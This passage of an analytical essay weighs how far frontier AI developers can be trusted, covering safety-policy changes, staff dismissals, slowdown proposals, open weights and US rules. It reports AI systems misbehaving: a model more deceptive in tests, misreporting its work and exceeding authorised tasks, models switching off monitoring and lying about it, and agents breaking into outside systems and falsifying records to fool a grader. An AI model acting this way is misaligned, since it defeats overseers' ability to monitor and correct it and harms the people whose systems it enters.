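On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or strong evidence that all its main competitors have contained the risk from such models. In the second case, it will wait until it has contained the risk as well as they have. Otherwise, it presents the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

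The main reason Anthropic gave was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace of development and the company would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also said that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were released before the results came in. Anthropic added that governments had done less than it had hoped.

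The arithmetic partly supports Anthropic. Suppose three developers each build a system like the one in the first row of the table, each with r at 0.6, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one system escapes is then about 81%. If one developer becomes perfectly reliable, the chance falls only to about 69%. That reduction is still significant, and Anthropic gives it up because it predicts that pausing would only help less careful rivals. Every developer can make the same prediction about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

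Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, raised several further objections. A developer that has publicly promised to pause damages its reputation if it releases a dangerous model anyway, and Anthropic had removed that deterrent. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken them too. If the problem really was collective, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. And although it promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals in exchange, it would mostly be assessing its own work.

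Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably than at first. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They noted that the old rules gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a halt. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place. Purnell, in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, pointed to the company's push for a stock-market listing as soon as that year, a pressure that Anthropic did not list among its reasons for the change.

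People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. The policy had contained an escape clause since 2023. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version it covered any case in which a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but granted that people could easily think it was "binding ourselves to the mast". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that officially breaking the commitments showed more integrity than silently breaking them later. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never trusted the policy and asked people to notice that his cynicism had been right. A commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum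 LessWrong replied that he would gladly do so if someone could show him where Yudkowsky had said this beforehand.

Who is right about this matters little for estimating r. A reader who took the commitment at face value in 2023 would have expected Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were not ready, whereas a reader today should expect it to stop only in unusual circumstances. But Anthropic's candour about the change is a reason to believe its other statements.

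The 2023 framework required Anthropic to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, once its models became capable enough. In May 2025 it did so as a precaution, without being sure that the models had passed the threshold. It kept this promise when nobody was forcing it to, but it had also amended the promise as the deadline approached. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it had models at the current one, saying that this would add needless complexity. On 14 May it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, arguing that at this level of capability few employees could steal a model and that the bigger risk was users getting around its filters. Either change may have been sensible, but together they suggest that Anthropic's promises are good evidence of roughly what it will do and weak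 evidence that it will keep to details that prove inconvenient. The company has since published three more versions of the policy, all between April and May 2026.

### How outside reviewers grade the companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

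The best grade for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, was a D+. The reviewers also objected to how much discretion executives have. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group, and it was unclear whether anyone could halt a release at Google DeepMind without its leaders' agreement.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautioned that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that view. A panel of sceptics might have given higher marks for existential safety, or left the category out. Mistral complained that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers add their own safety controls. The four companies that did not answer the survey took the bottom four places. They may be the least careful,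 but the reviewers also had less information for giving them credit.

Nobody can convert a C+ into a value of r. The grades describe policies and disclosures as of 3 June, before the summer's break-ins. A company with excellent documents can still leave a test environment connected to the internet. The finding about weakened pledges depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

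### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on monitoring models through their written reasoning, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. A month earlier, a news site had published details of a new technique that made the thinking of OpenAI's model Astra harder to read. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators.

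OpenAI says that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It added that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not published details of what they did.

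The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni said he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and had first removed company secrets from it. Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

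Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. Mowshowitz found in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers because of OpenAI's history, but acknowledged that a company with good grounds for firing someone may have legal and ethical reasons to keep them private. That history includes OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A second disputed case makes the researchers' account somewhat more plausible, but real leaks also happen at companies.

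In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed". Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement is not evidence that the company agreed.

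The dismissals could make OpenAI less reliable even if it had good reasons for them. Employees are often the first to know when a safeguard is missing, and they will be slower to tell an auditor if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns, though he is not a neutral witness and nobody has surveyed the staff. OpenAI could reduce the harm by publishing clear rules for talking to outside evaluators, which the letter also requested, and it could do so without disclosing anything about the three dismissed employees.

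### Restraint, candour and pressure

On 28 September, three days before the dismissals, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT in October. The argument predicts that developers will not make such decisions. In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report accurately what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks, but Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for developers, when the company would normally want something new to show.

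Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI will release anything it can sell, but weaker evidence that it would put safety before profit, because an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product. OpenAI was also under heavy pressure. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian health database, its chief executive had just endorsed a slowdown, and it had halted some training of its top models the week before.

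Anthropic has made at least one sacrifice that is hard to explain as caution about a bad product. On the day it dropped its promise to pause, the Pentagon was threatening to force the company to let the military use its models on the government's terms. Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The dispute was about how people use AI rather than whether they can control it, but it shows that a commercial developer can keep a commitment under severe pressure. The reviewers who graded Anthropic first on safety still criticised its other military work.

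Developers have also published facts that hurt them. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models switched off monitoring during tasks, and in one of them GPT-6 Astra lied to the user about it. Anthropic has written that it cannot guarantee the safety of AI that can automate the work of large research teams. These admissions are evidence that the developers are honest, but not that they are careful. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September, Bengio complained that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful.

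What developers do when few people are watching can help show whether they are reliable or only responding to pressure. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards in 2025 without being forced to, and it published break-ins that nobody else had detected, although it looked for them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to. OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agents on the German wiki until reporters found out. A developer that behaves well under scrutiny is still safer than one that never does. But someone who estimates r from the autumn of 2026, when scrutiny was intense, will overestimate it for a quieter year.

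### Whether cautious staff should stay

If pressure makes developers more reliable, some of it may have to come from their own employees. But in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Bengio advised them to leave. He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He said he had once talked himself into ignoring the dangers of his own research because he loved it, and suspected that others were doing the same. He invited readers to join organisations such as LawZero, his nonprofit, which had just received more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. He was therefore recruiting from the companies he criticised, although he repeated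 the advice in November without the invitation, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

Some who left agree with him about the companies. David Robinson, who had led OpenAI's work on transparency about safety, quit in early October, a few weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but wrote that OpenAI was not taking the care he thought necessary. If he is right, the staff's good intentions are not enough to make r high.

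Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, made a case for staying and objecting, though not in direct reply to Bengio. He argued that staff who protest loudly, and sometimes quit in public, have changed what companies do, because many people inside want to do the right thing and the companies fear losing talent. He urged Anthropic's staff to oppose its draft federal AI bill in the same way. Enough employees are worried for such protests to matter. Wang counted 1,386 signatures on a petition for a slower pace of development, and guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of the staff of all frontier developers.

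In the earlier example, suppose a developer's cautious staff all resign and r falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The chance of losing control of its system rises from 43% to about 72%. Bengio's advice would then reduce the danger only if the departures more than offset this increase by slowing the company down or helping others build something safer. But if cautious staff mainly make a dangerous project run more smoothly and look more respectable, they weren't the reason r was 0.6, and little is lost when they leave. The effect of leaving probably varies by job. Someone who protects a model from thieves does useful work even at a careless company, because the company wants that protection too, while someone whose job is to object to a release is useful only if managers sometimes listen.

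Wiblin's strategy also depends on employees' threat to leave. A company has little reason to fear protests from employees who will never resign, and each employee can resign in protest only once. The dismissals weaken the strategy further because they show that a company can remove three of its most outspoken safety researchers in one afternoon.

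## Where the remedies for the two worries conflict

Someone can consistently distrust AI companies and fear losing control of AI, but the two worries favour different laws. If a few companies are unreliable, the obvious remedy is to spread AI more widely, with more competitors, open-weight models that anyone can run, and no requirement that newcomers get official approval. But it makes more sense to have few developers, restrict access to the most capable models and limit how fast anyone builds their successors if AI systems may escape control.

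In late July 2026, people in the AI industry asked Washington for both remedies. On 24 July, a coalition led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Within two weeks it had more than 270 signatories, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the government for the means to slow AI down. OpenAI signed the letter and endorsed the employees' statement.

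### The slowdown proposals

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though they did not yet ask anyone to slow down, because each company and each country is under pressure not to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks losing.

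Anthropic's staff supplied a little under half of the early signatures on the statement. According to a count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 546 Anthropic employees signed, about 10% of the workforce, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and Google DeepMind. The signers were not revolting against management, since Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Dario Amodei signed. Nate Soares thought the statement was too soft, and wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, it would be closed at once.

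Politicians also called for a slowdown before Amodei did. On 4 September, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the developers to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing.

Amodei's essay followed eight days later. Under his plan, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access close to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but more slowly. Amodei said he had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023 because models then were too weak to exhibit the dangerous behaviour, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models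 do exhibit it, so he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead explored how antitrust policy could allow joint safety testing and information sharing. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead warned that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei wanted government support for this reason. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

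By 30 November Amodei was asking for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed that a much more capable new model should not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. He also proposed letting regulators block the training or release of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he gave no values for the thresholds. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he conceded that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

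### Whether a slowdown would preserve the leaders' lead

Olson reports that David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown brokered by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Gavin Baker, who thought Amodei was sincere, said the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also accepted that Amodei was sincere, but thought that each proposal happened to benefit Anthropic and noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock-market listing.

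Amodei acknowledges this effect, writing that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He sees this as a merit, because companies are more likely to accept a plan that lets them keep their commercial position.

Whether a slowdown preserves a lead depends on which developers it binds. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another and both progress at the same speed. If both halve their speed, the follower needs twelve months to reach the point where the leader stands today, so the lead doubles in calendar time. If only the leader halves its speed, the follower catches up after twelve months. A rule that stops developers at a capability threshold until they have better safeguards lets the follower close the gap until it also reaches the threshold.

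Sacks had dared the leading AI companies to slow down on their own. He objected to their conditions, which included relief from antitrust law and evaluators to police competitors who are not at the frontier. In the same post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he said slowing down was good business after the Hugging Face break-in, because customers want predictable products and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to lawsuits. His proposal removes the suspicion that the companies want to preserve their lead, but once competitors catch up, it protects people only if those competitors are careful too.

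Anthropic has since done some of what he asked. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, again with an exception for safety. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic therefore gave up some of its lead, which a company interested only in keeping its lead would not do. But six weeks is a modest sacrifice, and Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

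His proposed law would also restrain the leaders first, because the waiting period applies to models much more capable than existing ones, but it could favour them later. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting smaller companies, but a rival that reaches the frontier would still bear the full cost of compliance. People who greatly fear a loss of control may accept this advantage in exchange for a slowdown.

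### What open-weight models solve and what they make worse

In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a group of companies compared open-weight models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

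Open weights solve part of the problem of trust. Researchers who study a closed model through its developer's service depend on the developer, which can change the model, forbid certain tests or end their access. Once they have downloaded the weights, they can run any test they like, repeat it on exactly the same model and examine the computation inside. But weights are harder to check than open-source software, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way programmers read source code. Researchers also can't tell from the weights what data the developer used, what went wrong in training or which stronger models it keeps in-house, so they can check a released model and still have good reason to distrust the company.

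Open weights also make users less dependent on one supplier. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. A business running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept access to it.

For someone worried about control, the same episode is an argument for closed models, because a company can withdraw them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, which it could not have done if thousands of people had already downloaded copies.

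Users can also remove the safeguards on an open-weight model. The weights do not include the filters that run on a developer's servers, so users must install filters themselves, and a skilled user can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. A developer that finds a flaw in a closed model can correct it for everyone, but users of an open model can keep the old version. Tests before release therefore matter more for open models, although models have become better at recognising when they are being tested.

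Many of these dangers concern misuse. In its reply to the companies' letter, Anthropic worried that capable models might let attackers quickly turn viruses into weapons, while defending against them would take years. It asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Loss of control becomes more likely if many people run a misaligned model and one escape is enough to do lasting damage. If 1,000 operators each have an independent 0.1% chance of letting it escape, the chance of at least one escape is about 63%. But if defenders can contain each escape, the number of operators matters much less.

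Defenders of open models correctly reply that keeping weights secret did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, a point the law firm Mishcon de Reya makes. But the episode is not evidence that open weights would have been safer, since most of the agents seem to have stopped when someone shut them down.

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, considers concentration the main risk. He fears that two or three companies could control a technology responsible for much of the world's economic growth, and that Europe would have to import it. In the interview reported in ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026), he blamed the runaway agents on poor design and supervision and said that AI is still software that its operators can disconnect. *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mensch also called the American safety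 debate a cover for his rivals' negligence and had no plans to slow down.

Mensch may well be right about negligence, but negligence is one way people could lose control. His remark about disconnecting AI also applies less to open-weight models, such as those his company releases, because each operator can switch off only its own copy.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has accused AI developers of stressing security problems in order to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, because it sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and in September it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. A reader who discounts Anthropic's warnings about open models because Anthropic sells closed ones should also discount Nvidia's reassurances.

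### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against drastic restrictions without relying on claims about anyone's motives. Their 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects on the economy and society to unfold over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, and they think people can remain in control without technical breakthroughs. They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from failures instead of trying to prevent them all by controlling a few developers. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse, for example by increasing inequality.

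The events of 2026 partly support the case for resilience, since Hugging Face detected the intruders and locked them out without help from OpenAI. The argument is also compatible with rapid progress in AI capabilities, because Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of methods from their adoption. But the agents began the break-in while still inside their developer's test environment, so it did not depend on adoption. AI developers have also adopted their own products quickly. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. The case for resilience is therefore strongest for dangers that spread through the wider economy, and weaker for recursive self-improvement, which could happen within one company.

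### Governments that can stop developers

Karpf wants governments, not companies, to enforce the limits. He points out that supervisors inside banks are effective because the law requires banks to have them and the government can impose heavy fines. But a government that can stop a developer could misuse that power. Le Pogam complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch.

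Recent events in the United States give some support to this fear. Nolan describes how, over two months in the summer of 2026, the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and released others, with few rules and little transparency. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and tier access to it. These decisions may have been sensible, but outsiders had little way to tell whether officials were protecting the public or favouring a company. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February also showed that officials may want to use the models themselves.

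A power to stop a model is less dangerous than a power to command it, because blocking a release does not give the regulator use of the model. The regulator can still extract other concessions by threatening to block a release. Published criteria, time limits and appeals to a court would make this harder. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so that a lenient federal government could not weaken safety rules everywhere. That would not protect people from a regulator that abuses its powers.

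### Control by a few people and control by nobody

Loss of control, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, is very hard or impossible to reverse. Control by a few people might be easier to undo, because human rulers die and quarrel, and they have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. They also generally want some other people to stay alive, a goal that a misaligned AI system might lack. But if AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials, a small group might hold power for a very long time. Mensch's fear is milder, since companies that dominate an economy are still subject to laws.

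How someone weighs these dangers depends partly on whom they trust. In an example with made-up figures, there is a 20% chance of losing control of AI if nobody slows down, and a 5% chance that a few people gain lasting domination. A slowdown led by careful companies lowers the risk of losing control to 10% and raises the risk of domination to 8%. Someone who considers both outcomes equally bad should welcome it, because the total risk falls from 25% to 18%. If the companies are careless and ambitious, the slowdown might lower the risk of losing control only to 17% and raise the risk of domination to 12%. The total would then rise to 29%, so the slowdown would do more harm than good.

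Distrust of the companies therefore weakens the case for letting them run a slowdown, since it lowers the expected benefit and raises the expected harm. Unreliable developers may also make doing nothing more dangerous. But suppose they raise the chance of losing control from 20% to 30%, and a slowdown would cut that chance by only three percentage points while adding seven points to the risk of domination. The slowdown would still do more harm than good, unless one considers loss of control more than about two and a third times as bad as domination.

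### Four policies compared

A general halt would go further than the slowdown proposals. In October 2025 hundreds of people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement calling for a suspension of work on artificial general intelligence (SiliconANGLE, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*, 2025). Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that its benefits are large, and that careful developers can make it safe. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still oppose a halt if every relevant country joined, since authoritarian states would then not be able to get ahead.

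| Policy | Distrust of companies | Fear of losing control | Distrust of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Eases it for released models, which anyone can test and keep | Aggravates it, because nobody can recall the models | Eases it, because officials have less power over access |
| Company-led slowdown | Aggravates it, because the leaders set the terms | Eases it while they keep their word and less careful rivals stay behind | Changes little, unless companies need exemptions from officials |
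| Slowdown under public authority | Eases it if the companies do not write the rules | Eases it more, because the limits bind every developer within reach of the law | Aggravates it |
| General halt | Eases it, although today's leaders keep their present models | Eases it most if all countries comply, but existing models remain | Aggravates it most, because enforcement requires wide surveillance of computing |

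The two policies that rely on public authority also need governments that want to use it. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The governments have moved a little since then. Amodei mentions in his November essay a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord in favor of embedded evaluators across the industry.

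People who distrust both companies and governments might prefer open release for most models, with government limits only on those above a threshold of danger. Officials would then have power over only a handful of developers, and everyone else would be free to compete. But this works only if open models stay well below the threshold. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released before the companies' July letter, came close to the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If the threshold were set at today's frontier, open models could reach it within a year, and governments would then have to restrict them or abandon the limit.

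## Rules that rely on the companies' own statements

Most of the rules that applied to frontier developers in December 2026 relied on what the companies said about themselves, rather than limiting how fast they could work or deciding which models they could release. A company promised an audit, published a policy or reported an incident, and some of the rules penalized it if the statement was false. The risk of a penalty makes such statements more informative, even to people who distrust the companies. The size of this effect depends on who could discover a false statement and what the company would lose if they did.

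| Rule | Company statement it relies on | Who could discover that it is false | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Promise to run controls and audits | The company's own auditors and board | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, reports on models and incidents | The state's Attorney General, mostly through tips and press reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
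| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | State officials | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, risk assessments, incident reports | The European Commission, which can also test models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Consumer-protection law | Public assurances of safety | Federal and state officials with subpoenas | Court orders, penalties, loss of profits |
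| Securities law | Listing documents | Investors and regulators, often after a loss | Damages |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Apart from the signatures, the text fills one page. It describes four layers of control:

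- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

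The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and contains no sanctions. Trump called it "morally binding". He also said the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the accord should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. In The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*, Elon Musk describes it as an agreement to grade each other's homework, which he thought much better than each company grading its own. The text actually calls for independent auditors, which would be better still. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei signed the accord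 but called it only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The best argument for the accord may be that it commits Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had both played down the danger, to outside audits.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States judges the accord by that committee's own standard. By law, the agreements the committee negotiates with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official objects that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, which nobody can prove false, and that they use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly. This is a little harsh, because the accord's closing lines, quoted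 in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), add that the companies "are committed to doing this". That is a commitment in Katherine Hawley's sense, so people who doubt that the companies will keep it can now be said to distrust them.

It is much harder to tell whether the companies have kept the accord. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports two legal experts' complaints that it leaves terms such as "alignment" undefined and lets companies define safety for themselves. Wheeler (2026) made a similar criticism in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*. The auditors report to the board, and the four layers don't oblige a company to publish what they find. If an auditor told a board that the company's controls had failed and the board did nothing, the public might never know.

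The Biden administration had obtained similar promises in 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies committed to internal and external security testing and to public reports on what their systems could and could not do. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that such promises could have legal force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Congress never turned the commitments into law, but California did so in part. California State Senate material described SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener promoted, as codifying the industry's voluntary commitments. The accord's steps could also become law, and its text allows that this may one day make sense.

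### What California requires

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public does not see those summaries.

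The law forbids a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

This ban applies to warnings as well as assurances. A company that called its model catastrophically dangerous to attract investors, while knowing that it was not, would break the law, as would one that hid a danger. Critics who regard the warnings as marketing could therefore take their evidence to the Attorney General. But the law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A statement must meet both conditions, so a company that sincerely believed something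 unreasonable is not exempt. Legislators added this exemption late, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

The same late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. Suppose a company would gain $5 million by hiding a bad test result and thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to exceed $25 million to make hiding it unprofitable. A $1 million fine would not deter this company even if it were certain to be caught, unless it also feared for its reputation or expected the state to count many violations.

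Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its models had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the incident met these conditions, because the agents falsified parts of their records but apparently did so to fool an automated grader. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though from 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without names.

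*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the law a good first step but notes that nobody systematically checks whether companies comply. The Attorney General has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. The law also sets no minimum standard. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, which would leave it with few commitments to violate.

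### The first complaint under SB 53

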